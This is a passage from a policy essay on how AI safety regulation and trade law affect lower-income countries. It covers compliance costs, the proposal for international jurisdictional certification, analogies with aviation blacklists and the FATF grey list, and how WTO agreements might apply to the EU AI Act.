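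Companies may also skip small markets for financial reasons. The fixed-cost model applies in reverse here, because the seller is huge and the market is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects sales of $3 million a year in a country, at a margin of 50%, and that legal work, local staff and support there cost $1.2 million. It would earn $300,000 and launch. If the country then required its own safety test, at $500,000 a year, the developer would lose $200,000 and stay out. In Germany, the same test would cost very little relative to sales. A lower-income country's own rules may therefore do more to keep frontier models out than rules written in Brussels, which is a problem for Danish's advice that each country should write its own mix.

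### Safety, security and commercial motives

Only some of these restrictions have much to do with safety. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, lists other reasons why officials interfere with trade in AI. Business leaders press them to hold back foreign competitors, and some officials want leverage over other governments, want their country to rely on its own suppliers, or believe that national security requires slowing a rival down. Her main example is the American limits on China's access to advanced chips. She thinks such policies can make it harder for countries with less money and expertise to build AI for their own needs, whether or not anyone intends that.

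The table gives the most likely motive for each restriction. These are inferences, since governments and companies don't always state their reasons and often have more than one.

| Restriction | Likeliest motive | What would probably end it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer offers a new model only to selected customers | Safety, or a shortage of computing power | Better safeguards, or more chips |
| The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | National security | A government decision |
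| The US government examines models before release | National security and safety | A change of policy |
| A developer does not launch in a small country | Commercial | Higher sales or lower launch costs |
| Governments limit exports of advanced chips | National security and competition | A change in relations between the countries |

Looking at whom a restriction treats differently can help tell the motives apart. If the reason is safety, careful hospitals in Kumasi and Ohio should have the same access, and both should gain it once the safeguards work. A restriction based on the customer's nationality is more likely to be about security, and one based on how much the customer spends is probably commercial. The distinction matters in judging safety standards because, if the government's concern was who was using Anthropic's models, relaxing the standards would not have restored access any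 sooner.

### Open-weight models

Lower-income buyers can protect themselves to some extent with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. If the Lagos bank runs such a model on its own computers, neither the developer nor the US government can switch it off. Local developers also build on these models. Sarvam built Sarvam M on Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, before it trained its own from scratch. Sarvam M scored 8 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, and Sarvam 105B scores 18.

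Frontier rules could make large open-weight models rarer. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's exemptions for open-source models no longer apply, and the developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. Llama 3.1-405B is over that threshold, though Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before the rules began. Some of these duties are poorly suited to open models, because a developer can hardly protect published weights from theft or recall copies from thousands of other people's computers. A cautious company might therefore keep its next large model private. California's law avoids part of this problem because its security duty covers only "unreleased" parameters. Neither California nor New York bans open release.

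There is a real safety argument for limiting open release, because anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away, and nobody can withdraw it after someone discovers a dangerous ability. People in lower-income countries would be among the victims of misuse, but they would also lose more than others from a ban, because fewer of their firms can afford the private alternatives.

### What data would settle it

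Two rough formulas show what researchers would need to measure. The yearly loss from exclusion is the number of local firms that foreign rules shut out times the profit each one loses. The yearly loss from reduced access is the number of local users times the extra value the missing model would give each of them per month times the months of delay. As an invented example, suppose that rules shut out 50 firms that would each have earned $60,000 a year, and that a million people wait two months a year for models worth an extra $2 a month to each of them. Exclusion would then cost $3 million a year and reduced access $4 million. If the delay were one month, exclusion would be the larger loss.

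The extra value of the delayed model is the hardest part to measure, because it depends on the best model people can use in the meantime. If a free open-weight model translates letters nearly as well, a delay does a translator very little harm. It could do much more harm to a bank that needs the newest model to find security flaws.

The most useful record would show when each frontier model became available in each country and the developer's reason for any gap. Researchers could then compare models just above and just below a threshold, before and after the rule took effect. If, after August 2026, models above 10^25 FLOP began to reach Ghana later while smaller ones arrived as quickly as before, the EU's rules would be a likely cause. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that larger models also cost more to run.

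To find out whether frontier rules exclude firms in lower-income countries, researchers would need to survey AI firms there, including those that gave up on foreign markets, and ask which rule stopped them. Counting the firms whose own models pass each threshold would show how many face frontier duties directly. To assess the safety risk in these countries, researchers would need incident reports that record where the harm happened. California's yearly incident summaries begin in 2027, but the law doesn't require them to include the country where the harm happened.

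## The case for making market access depend on AI safety certification

In the cases so far, exporters lost sales as a side effect of a safety rule. Some researchers want to use the loss of a market deliberately, as a threat to push governments to supervise AI properly. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) give the fullest version of this proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They suggest that governments set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries instead of companies, which they call jurisdictional certification.

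A country would earn its certificate by writing the IAIO's minimum standards into its own law and showing that its regulators can enforce them. Members would then refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell such a country advanced chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that uncertified countries would be "excluded from valuable trade relationships". Their plan does not cover military AI, and they argue in an appendix that WTO rules would permit the bans.

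The argument for threatening to deny market access to uncertified AI is that the harms of AI cross borders. If one country licenses its developers strictly and its neighbour doesn't, a careless developer can operate from the neighbouring country. Governments that fear losing the industry may then weaken their own rules.

### What a country would have to license

Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that the IAIO could require each country to issue. A developer would need the first for each model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and they suggest 10^24 FLOP as the threshold. The developer would have to tell the regulator in advance what data and chips it planned to use, and either the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. A company that trains such models would also need a second licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct.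 The third kind is for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

These figures date from 2023, and Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the first as algorithms became more efficient. By the estimate in the previous section, the largest model from the Indian company Sarvam would fall just below the 2023 threshold. But Sarvam trained its models on thousands of chips, so the data centre it used would need a licence, and India would need an authority able to issue and enforce it. A country with no large data centre would have little to license, but it would still have to show that it could detect one.

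The proposal is less clear about which goods the import ban would cover. One passage would require members to check where developers trained the AI behind a product. Under that rule, the Nairobi start-up could keep selling its hiring tool to German employers as long as the United States, where its model comes from, had a certificate. Another passage allows only products whose whole supply chain lies in certified countries. Under that rule, Germany would have to refuse the tool if Kenya had no certificate, and a German software company that used the start-up as a subcontractor would probably drop it to protect its own sales.

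### Why members would have to enforce the ban

A country that refuses cheap uncertified goods bears the cost itself, while the benefit goes to everyone. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten countries join a ban and each loses $2 billion a year by turning these goods away. A member that quietly keeps buying them avoids that loss, while the other nine keep up the pressure on outsiders. All ten have this incentive to free-ride, so the ban may collapse.

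Trager and colleagues would solve this by making enforcement of the ban a condition of certification. A member that stopped enforcing the ban would lose its own certificate, and the other nine would have to stop buying its AI products. If those sales earned the member $5 billion a year, cheating would cost more than it saved. Harack (2024) calls this "strong" enforcement in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, a set of slides on the plan. Under the "basic" version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade.

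A member profits from staying as long as it earns more each year from selling AI products to the other members than it loses by refusing uncertified goods. Each new member raises the others' earnings by adding a market, and reduces their losses because fewer sellers remain outside. When a member leaves, both effects reverse. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade of further departures.

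The plan therefore depends heavily on who joins first. If the United States stayed out, members would have to refuse goods made with American AI, which would make *C* enormous. Someone would also have to revoke a powerful member's certificate if it broke the rules. The proposal would give countries with advanced AI industries a large say in running the IAIO, since they might not join otherwise, but this would make them harder to punish.

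### What poorer countries would get

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that smaller and poorer states could not afford a regulator as capable as those of the United States or China. Their main answer is monitoring as a service. If a government asked, the IAIO would inspect the companies in its territory and report whether they met the standards. The government would remain responsible for penalties. This would save the country the cost of building a technical agency and keeping it up to date.

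Poorer members could also get help writing regulations, including experts on loan from other countries. The IAIO or a separate body would share safe AI technologies and promote wide access to their benefits. Countries without frontier developers would have seats on the board. Trager and colleagues say that developing countries could take part at low cost, but they don't estimate the cost of the monitoring service or say who would pay for it.

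The price matters because a certificate is a fixed cost for a country, much as *F* is for a firm. The numbers in this table are invented.

| US$ million a year | Larger exporter | Smaller exporter |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related exports to members | 500 | 10 |
| Profit on them at a 20% margin | 100 | 2 |
| Cost of the country's own regulator | 5 | 5 |
| Gain from certification with its own regulator | 95 | −3 |
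| Cost if the IAIO does the monitoring | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from certification with IAIO monitoring | 99 | 1 |

Without the service, the smaller exporter's government would lose money by seeking a certificate, and its few AI companies would lose their foreign customers. With the service, joining is only just worthwhile. The US seafood rule divided large and small suppliers in a similar way.

Access to chips is a limited incentive to seek certification. Trager and colleagues note that certification would probably be necessary for buying restricted chips but not sufficient, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons. A poor country could pay for a regulator, earn its certificate and still be unable to buy the chips.

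### What has happened since 2023

No government has set up an IAIO or adopted its import ban, although Harack argues that the plan wouldn't need a treaty. Parts of the plan exist separately, such as the computing thresholds in EU and American laws and American limits on chip exports. According to Fudan University, the United States this year withdrew a draft rule that would have linked chip licences to the computing power a buyer wanted.

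*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* grades countries on matters similar to those an IAIO would audit. Its criteria include whether a country takes part in international recognition of AI certificates, and whether its compliance reviews or market-access rules cover AI services from abroad. A low grade has no effect on trade, so the grades are weak evidence of how a country would behave if its exports were at stake. The aviation, shipping and finance systems on which Trager and colleagues based their plan provide better evidence.

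### Airlines from countries with weak oversight

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground airlines, so the pressure to improve comes from governments with large markets, as in shipping, where ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fail international standards.

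The US Federal Aviation Administration itself assesses foreign regulators, and it rates the country rather than each airline. If a country fails, its airlines can generally keep their existing US flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. Bangladesh, Pakistan and Russia were among the countries that had a failing rating in 2025.

The EU publishes a list of banned airlines. When it doesn't trust a country's regulator, it usually bans every airline that regulator supervises. After the June 2025 update, the list covered all or nearly all the airlines of 17 countries for this reason, and 13 of them were lower-income, including Nepal, Tanzania and Sierra Leone.

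These restrictions can shift traffic to foreign competitors. After the FAA failed Mexico's regulator in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023, while American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. India's airlines were in the same position from January 2014 to April 2015. The airlines could do little to end the restrictions, because their regulator had to correct its faults and pass another FAA assessment. In India, that meant hiring more flight inspectors.

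Leaving the European list can take longer. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and lifted the last bans in 2018. But it let Garuda, the national airline, return in 2009 after checking it separately. It has also exempted Angola's national airline from its ban on Angolan carriers. So the EU's system starts from the country but can exempt a well-run company, which the IAIO plan does not allow.

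ICAO's approval does not guarantee access either. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the serious safety concern the audit had raised. Trager and colleagues cite this as an example of the help an international body can organise. Yet Kyrgyz airlines were still on the EU's list of banned airlines in 2025. The same could happen with AI, because the proposal lets large states run their own assessments alongside the IAIO's.

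As evidence that such systems improve safety, Trager and colleagues cite the fall in civil aviation accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. This fall is very weak evidence of what the country-based bans achieved, because aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved enormously over those years, and the bans came only near the end of the period (the American programme began in 1992 and the EU list in 2006).

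The bans keep poorly supervised airlines away from American and European airports, but it is harder to show that they protect people who fly within the listed countries. Nepal's airlines had been on the EU's list for nine years when a domestic flight crashed near Pokhara in January 2023, killing all 72 people on board. One crash is not enough to tell whether flying in Nepal would have been more dangerous without the ban, but the ban clearly had not solved the country's aviation safety problems.

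### The financial grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. FATF asks governments to take special precautions with the countries on the "black list", which are Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to correct their weaknesses under closer monitoring.

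In June 2026 the grey list had 22 members, including Kenya, Nepal, Haiti and Vietnam as well as Monaco and Kuwait, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October. Thirteen of the remaining 18 were lower-income countries under the World Bank's mid-2025 classification.

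To get off FATF's grey list, a country must substantially complete an action plan, and FATF then sends a team to check that the reforms are working. Côte d'Ivoire took two years, slightly less than Monaco, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo took four. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam is still on the list and has received a warning about slow reform. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021 and has missed all its deadlines amid a social and security crisis. So a poor country can get off as fast as a rich one, but a country whose state barely functions may not get off at all.

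The grey list carries no formal penalty. FATF (2026) does not ask banks to apply extra checks to these countries, and its standards do not call for cutting off whole classes of customers, but banks do so anyway. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) attribute this to the cost of enhanced checks. One bank in Britain reported that these checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a relationship with a foreign bank that would normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain.

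Suppose the British bank receives £8,000 in revenue from handling payments for a bank in Nairobi. Before the extra checks, its profit is £5,600. Afterwards it loses at least £1,400, so it closes the account, and all the Nairobi bank's customers, including the honest ones, lose that route for payments.

Collin and colleagues measured the effect of grey-listing using monthly counts of payment messages on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Between 2004 and 2014, countries added to the grey list received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad, with no consistent change in the payments they sent. Exporters depend on incoming payments, but the study found only limited evidence of an effect on trade. The decline did not come mainly from countries with strict controls, which suggests that fear of regulators was not the whole explanation.

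The best-known estimate is much larger. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, studied investment and lending from abroad. The difficulty is that countries don't join the list at random. A government that supervises its banks badly may also manage its economy badly, and foreign investors might have left in any case. The model is, in slightly simplified form:

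*inflows* = *a* × *listed* + controls + a constant for each country + error

Here *inflows* is capital entering the country in a quarter as a share of that quarter's GDP, and *listed* is 1 around the time of grey-listing and 0 otherwise. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, too many to use at once. They used a machine-learning method called lasso to pick those that best predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that best predicted grey-listing. Controlling for both sets reduces the risk that *a* captures the effect of something else.

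The estimate of *a* is −7.6, meaning that inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. The size of the loss depends on how long a period around the announcement counts as the time of listing. It is 4.8% with one quarter on either side and 8.2% with four. The listing periods also make up only about 0.7% of the observations. In a simpler comparison over time, inflows fell sharply and then recovered, which suggests investors overreacted at first.

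*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer study, finds a smaller effect. It uses related methods and also looks for a sudden drop on the date FATF publishes its decision. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | What it measured | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Number of cross-border payments | 7–10% fewer received |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
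| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

For an economy of roughly Kenya's size, with an annual GDP of $120 billion, the largest estimate implies a loss of about $2.3 billion in a quarter, and the newer study's range implies a loss of $390 million to $780 million. Even the low figure is large for a penalty that FATF never formally imposes. Several earlier studies, mostly using annual data, found little or no effect, perhaps because a short, sharp fall is hard to see in annual figures.

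Lagarda and Verastegui also find that the loss falls mainly on emerging and developing economies, a wider group than lower-income countries, and that countries recover only 40% to 70% of it after leaving the list. Banks that have closed an account must pay to set up the relationship again, and some choose not to. A country can therefore keep losing money because of a weakness it has already corrected.

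Trager and colleagues report that 36% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2012 and 76% did by 2022. That is good evidence that governments change their laws under this kind of pressure, though the threat of listing was only one of several influences. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure, and Lagarda and Verastegui do not claim that listing reduces crime. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI regulator could similarly have a licensing law and a website but no staff able to inspect a data centre.

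Unlike grey-listing, the IAIO's penalty would be a legal ban, so an affected company could lose all its sales to members instead of paying more for some transactions. But the ban would cover only goods that contain AI, which are still a small part of most poor countries' exports, whereas grey-listing can affect anyone who receives money from abroad. For now, the ban would probably cost a country like Kenya less in total than grey-listing, but hurt its AI companies more.

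### A careful firm under a weak regulator

The Nairobi start-up already bears some of the cost of its government's failings. Kenya has been on the grey list since February 2024, and FATF wants it to supervise banks better, investigate more money laundering and set up oversight of trusts, among other things. A software company can't do any of this. Under the IAIO plan, the start-up would depend on the government again, because only a state can request the monitoring service, so it couldn't get an inspection by asking for one itself. The factory owner in Kampala with the spotless plant had the same problem when the EU banned fish from Lake Victoria.

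The alternative is to check each company. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends that accredited third parties certify AI systems. Accreditation bodies already recognise one another's work through international networks, and the paper recommends extending that recognition to AI. A careful firm could then earn certification that is recognised abroad, even if its own government's oversight was weak.

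Supporters of country-level certification can reply that checks on single firms are easy to evade, especially when the product is software. A company can show the auditor one version of a model and sell another, or change the model the day after the audit. If it fails the audit, it can close and reopen under a new name. It also pays the auditor, who may want its business next year. A government can search offices, demand a data centre's records and prosecute people who lie. Trager and colleagues give another reason for leaving inspection to national regulators, which is that foreign inspectors might take a developer's technical secrets back to their own countries.

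In a hypothetical country, 80 AI exporters are careful and 20 are careless. Auditors who check each firm catch 15 of the careless ones and wrongly fail 4 of the careful ones. A ban on the whole country would also keep out the other 5 careless firms, along with the other 76 careful ones. The ban is better than the audits only if the harm from one careless firm is more than about 15 times the loss to one careful firm. If evasion is so easy that auditors catch only 5 careless firms, the ban keeps out 15 more careless firms than the audits do, and the ratio falls to about 5.

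A hiring tool that ranks applicants unfairly does harm, but probably not 15 times as much as an honest start-up loses when it is shut out of the market, especially since German clients can test the tool and stop using it. Checking firms looks better for products like this. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is different, because a single failure could do more damage than all the country's exports are worth.

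Yet refusing imports would not protect anyone from that model. An epidemic that starts with a model trained in an uncertified country would reach Germany whether or not Germans buy that country's software. A developer that never sells abroad would also never apply for a foreign certificate, so checks on exporters would miss it. The ban helps only if the threat of it persuades the government to supervise its developers. The evidence from FATF is encouraging about whether such threats lead governments to pass laws, but it doesn't show whether those laws work. The threat also works best on countries that sell a lot of AI to members, since other countries have little to lose by ignoring it.

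Companies can also avoid a country-level ban by moving. The Nairobi start-up could register in Ireland, train its models there and sell to Germany as an Irish company. If Ireland supervised it properly, German buyers would get the protection the plan is meant to provide. But Kenya would lose the company and its taxes, and would have less reason to build a regulator.

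## Would world trade law stop an unfair AI standard?

Suppose Kenya's government decides that the EU AI Act treats the Nairobi start-up unfairly. Kenya would have to bring the complaint to the WTO, because only governments can. It would also have to say which WTO treaty the Act breaks, which depends largely on whether a hiring tool counts as a good or a service.

### What the TBT Agreement requires

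Kenya would rather argue under the TBT Agreement, which covers technical rules for goods and bars governments from treating a foreign product worse than a similar one made at home or in another country. The AI Act imposes the same duties on all sellers of high-risk systems, but only those outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there. The EU would probably reply that its officials need someone they can hold responsible under European law. Past rulings allow a rule to burden foreign products more if the extra burden comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction, so Kenya might well lose this point.

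The fixed cost of compliance, *F*, is even harder to challenge as discrimination. The test compares foreign products with domestic ones, not small firms with large ones, and a ten-person company in Portugal also has to pay *F*.

A technical regulation must also restrict trade no more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as protecting health or preventing deception. A government challenging a regulation on this ground normally has to name a reasonably available alternative that restricts trade less and protects people equally well. Kenya could have pointed to the Act's simplified quality-management system, which the EU at first reserved for the smallest firms, then opened to all small and medium-sized firms in 2026. That change suggests the original rule was stricter than necessary, though the EU could say it chose to accept slightly more risk.

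Governments must base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. This rule helped Peru, then a lower-middle-income country, win a case against the EU in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European and North African waters, although a Codex standard let sellers use the name for related fish if they added, for example, the country of origin. The EU changed its rule in 2003.

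Peru could point to a document that answered the exact question in dispute, but Kenya has no equivalent for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, sets no level of accuracy or fairness for the EU to exceed. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, describes existing AI standards as closer to guidelines, which leave governments a lot of discretion when writing them into law.

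International standards can also protect a country that follows them. If a technical regulation follows one and pursues an objective listed in the agreement, WTO panels presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and the exporter's government has to prove otherwise. Azevedo notes that Australia claimed this presumption for its plain tobacco packaging, but the panel decided that the World Health Organization treaty guidelines Australia had followed weren't a standard in the required sense.

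The EU could claim the presumption even for a standard that poorer countries had little part in writing. WTO members agreed in 2000 that international standards bodies should be open to all of them. In a dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in WTO disputes, asked whether a country that wanted to join a standards body would automatically get an invitation. A body could pass this test even if few countries took part. In 2024 the ISO and IEC committee on AI had 40 participating members and 25 observers, few of them from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia.

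Governments must also notify other WTO members of draft rules that depart from international standards and could significantly affect trade, early enough for them to comment. Azevedo estimates that members had notified about 500 measures on digital products by July 2024. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, more than two years before adopting it, so Kenya had time to object.

World trade law may not help if a German employer insists on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because WTO members disagree about whether the TBT Agreement covers private standards at all.

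### The demand for evidence in food safety

Governments have to prove more when they restrict food. Under the SPS Agreement, they must base a safety measure on a risk assessment and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence. They also need a scientific justification for any limit stricter than the Codex one. Under the TBT Agreement, scientific information is only one of the things a government may consider when it assesses a risk.

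The EU lost a WTO case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained, and in 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that the EU's evidence didn't support the ban. The EU's studies covered the hormones' general dangers but didn't assess the risk from residues in meat. But the ruling also allowed governments to rely in good faith on the views of a minority of respected scientists.

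The Act's rules on hiring tools would probably pass a similar test, because researchers can give a tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often it treats them differently. The EU would find it harder to defend its threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do, and nobody has shown that serious danger begins there rather than at half or ten times that amount. Regulators could estimate how many liver cancers a given aflatoxin limit would prevent because doctors had counted cases for decades, but no such record exists for models that help people build biological weapons.

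When evidence is insufficient, the SPS Agreement lets a government act provisionally on what it has, but the government must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. If AI rules worked like this, the EU could keep its threshold while it collected results from AI evaluations, but would have to raise it if models just above it proved harmless. That would benefit an Indian developer such as Sarvam, which could soon build a model of that size.

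But a demand for evidence favours governments that can pay for research. The EU has an AI Office that can test models. If Ghana wanted to restrict a foreign chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in Twi, it would face the same burden of proof with far fewer scientists. The provisional rule would help Ghana at first, but it would still have to pay for the follow-up.

### Goods, services or both

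The TBT Agreement covers only goods, while services come under another WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Sekine (2024), in *EUs AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, thinks AI can be a good or a service. The software in a robot crosses the border as part of a good, while a program that gives advice online looks like a service. Car navigation could be both, since a driver can buy a device or download an app.

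The Nairobi start-up's clients use its tool over the internet, so the tool looks like a service. The EU has sided with countries that want services rules to apply to online content even when it could also be sold as a physical product. But the EU notified the AI Act to the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade in goods, and the Act treats AI systems much like products, with a CE mark.

*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) argues that the EU AI Act is a technical regulation under the TBT Agreement. The test from earlier disputes is that the rule must apply to an identifiable product, set the product's characteristics, and be mandatory. Soprana argues that the products here are those that use AI, and that the Act sets their characteristics according to risk. Soprana also concludes that the Act's outright bans on certain uses of AI could conflict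 with both the TBT Agreement and GATS.

The weakest step concerns product characteristics. Some of the Act's duties shape the finished tool, such as the duty to make it record its own operation. Others cover company practices, such as how it manages risk or chooses training data. In a dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body required a sufficient link between a production method and the product's characteristics. The level of risk also depends on use, so the same program could be high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it sorts customers' emails.

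A more recent ruling supports Soprana's side. In 2024 a panel hearing Malaysia's complaint about EU rules on palm oil accepted that being "renewable" could be a characteristic of a biofuel, even though the label doesn't depend on what the fuel itself is like. By the same reasoning, being "high-risk" might be a characteristic of a hiring tool, though later panels don't have to follow that reasoning.

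If the tool is a service, Kenya's position is much weaker.

| | Goods (TBT Agreement) | Services (GATS) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of foreign and domestic sellers | All products | Only sectors the importing country has listed |
| Rules no stricter than necessary | All technical regulations | Only listed sectors, and the full membership has never agreed detailed rules |
| International standards | Required unless unsuitable | One factor to consider |
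| Warning of new rules | Notice of drafts, with time to comment | A report at least once a year on changes already made |

Kenya would first have to show that the EU had listed the sector the AI service belongs to. Soprana's thesis, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the classification of AI-powered services as one of several reasons why it is uncertain how rules from the early 1990s apply. A hiring tool, for example, could be a computer service or a recruitment service. If the EU had opened only one of these sectors, the case would depend on how the tool was classified.

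Even in a listed sector, the EU could rely on exceptions for measures necessary to protect health, privacy, public morals or public order. WTO judges would weigh the importance of these aims, how much the Act contributes to them and how much it restricts trade, then ask whether a less restrictive option was available. Sekine sees this test as the EU's biggest hurdle, because the Act can keep a system off the market altogether, but concludes that the Act can be consistent with WTO rules.

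### A defence for bans on uncertified countries

The 2023 proposal to certify countries would ban imports outright, which the general WTO treaty on goods normally forbids. Trager and colleagues argue that WTO rules would still permit the ban. To survive a challenge, it would have to fall under one of the treaty's exceptions, which cover measures necessary to protect life or health and some national security measures.

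The closest precedent is a dispute over an American law that banned shrimp from countries the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The United States objected only to how boats caught the shrimp, much as countries under the certification plan might object to a product only because of where its AI was trained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a ban but ruled that the United States had applied this one unfairly. The United States had expected other countries to copy its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. It had also refused shrimp from boats that used the right nets because their countries were not certified.

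The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that worked equally well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body approved the revised scheme. The AI plan fits that ruling in one respect, because it would let each country choose how to meet the minimum standards. It would have more trouble with the part of the 1998 ruling about boats with the right nets, because a careful start-up in an uncertified country is in the same position as those boats and the plan has no way to let it in.

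### China's complaint about the AI Act

Only one government's objections to the AI Act have had a full hearing at the WTO. In March 2022, while the Act was still a draft, China raised a specific trade concern, which is a committee complaint that doesn't start a legal dispute. The concern initially had eight points, according to *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements* (Lachmann, 2025). The table shows three of China's objections.

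| China's objection | The EU's answer | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of an AI system is too broad | It must cover future technology, and it builds on the OECD's definition | New wording, still broad |
| Authorities should not see source code | They need it to check high-risk systems and must give reasons | They can see it only if other checks are not enough |
| The fines may be disproportionate | They follow the model of EU data-protection law | The maximum fell from €20 million or 4% of turnover to €15 million or 3% for most breaches, and rose from €30 million or 6% to €35 million or 7% for banned uses |

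Some of these changes favored China, but there is little sign that China caused them. Lachmann found that the EU used the meetings to explain its draft rather than take suggestions, and Azevedo also found little discussion of the merits.

The source-code rule may have changed because of a different agreement, on digital trade. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, a press report based on internal European Commission documents, describes requests from the Commission's trade department to the officials drafting the Act, and attributes the narrower access to that agreement. If the report is right, trade commitments did soften the Act, but through a deal outside the committee. Lower-income countries have few such deals. Azevedo lists five trade agreements with specific AI provisions, all of which link high-income countries, such as Singapore, Britain and New Zealand,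 and mostly encourage cooperation.

China is one of the EU's largest trading partners, yet it got mostly explanations rather than concessions. Kenya has less bargaining power, though the EU might find it easier to make a concession to a country whose AI companies don't compete with EU companies.

### Who complains about digital rules

Lachmann found that members had raised 47 specific trade concerns about digital products in the TBT committee by the summer of 2025, 25 of them since 2020. These include concerns about cybersecurity and telecoms rules as well as AI. Several members can raise the same concern, so the first column below adds up to more than 47.

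| Member | Concerns raised | Concerns answered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 3 |
| China | 21 | 19 |
| European Union | 18 | 16 |
| Japan | 17 | 0 |

The remaining nine concerns were about rules in India (three), South Korea and Russia (two each), and Britain and Viet Nam (one each). India and Viet Nam are lower-middle-income countries, so lower-income members have had to defend their own digital rules four times, and they have seldom challenged anyone else's. Lachmann observes that smaller developing members have hardly taken part, although they do raise concerns about other kinds of trade. One exception is the oldest case, from 2000, when Egypt supported an American complaint about an EU rule on electrical equipment.

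They may stay away because they have little digital trade to protect, or because they can't spare officials to follow the subject. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023), which covers a single committee meeting, offers some support for the first explanation. Mexico and the Dominican Republic joined the United States in raising a concern about Irish alcohol rules, and Guatemala, Colombia and Cuba were among the supporters. Only China raised one about an EU cybersecurity rule. These countries sell rum or tequila abroad and followed the Irish rules closely. But none of them is a lower-income country in the sense used here, so the list doesn't show whether Kenya or Ghana would have the staff to do the same for software.

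Complaining at the WTO is easy and forces the other government to keep defending its rule before all members, but it seldom settles a digital case. Lachmann counts 26 meetings since 2017 at which members raised China's Cybersecurity Law, often repeating earlier statements. WTO records list 25 concerns in the TBT committee as fully or partly resolved, and none of them is digital.

The newer disputes are even more political. In May 2026 China objected to a draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU designate certain countries as cybersecurity risks (Feng, 2026, *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*). Third World Network, a non-governmental organisation, reported that China also took the complaint to the WTO's services council. Judging suppliers by their country resembles jurisdictional certification in some ways, so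 WTO members' handling of this complaint may show how they would respond to a ban on uncertified AI.

### What a ruling would be worth

Kenya could go further and start a formal dispute, which no government has yet done over a digital trade concern. But the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case unfinished by appealing. Some members, including the EU, China, Pakistan and Benin but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, so a country in that group could still get a final ruling against the EU.

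Winning a case doesn't guarantee that the losing country will change its rules either. In 2005, Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, in one of the few rulings on services sold over the internet. The United States responded by moving to withdraw its promise to open that sector. Arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, far too little to change American law.

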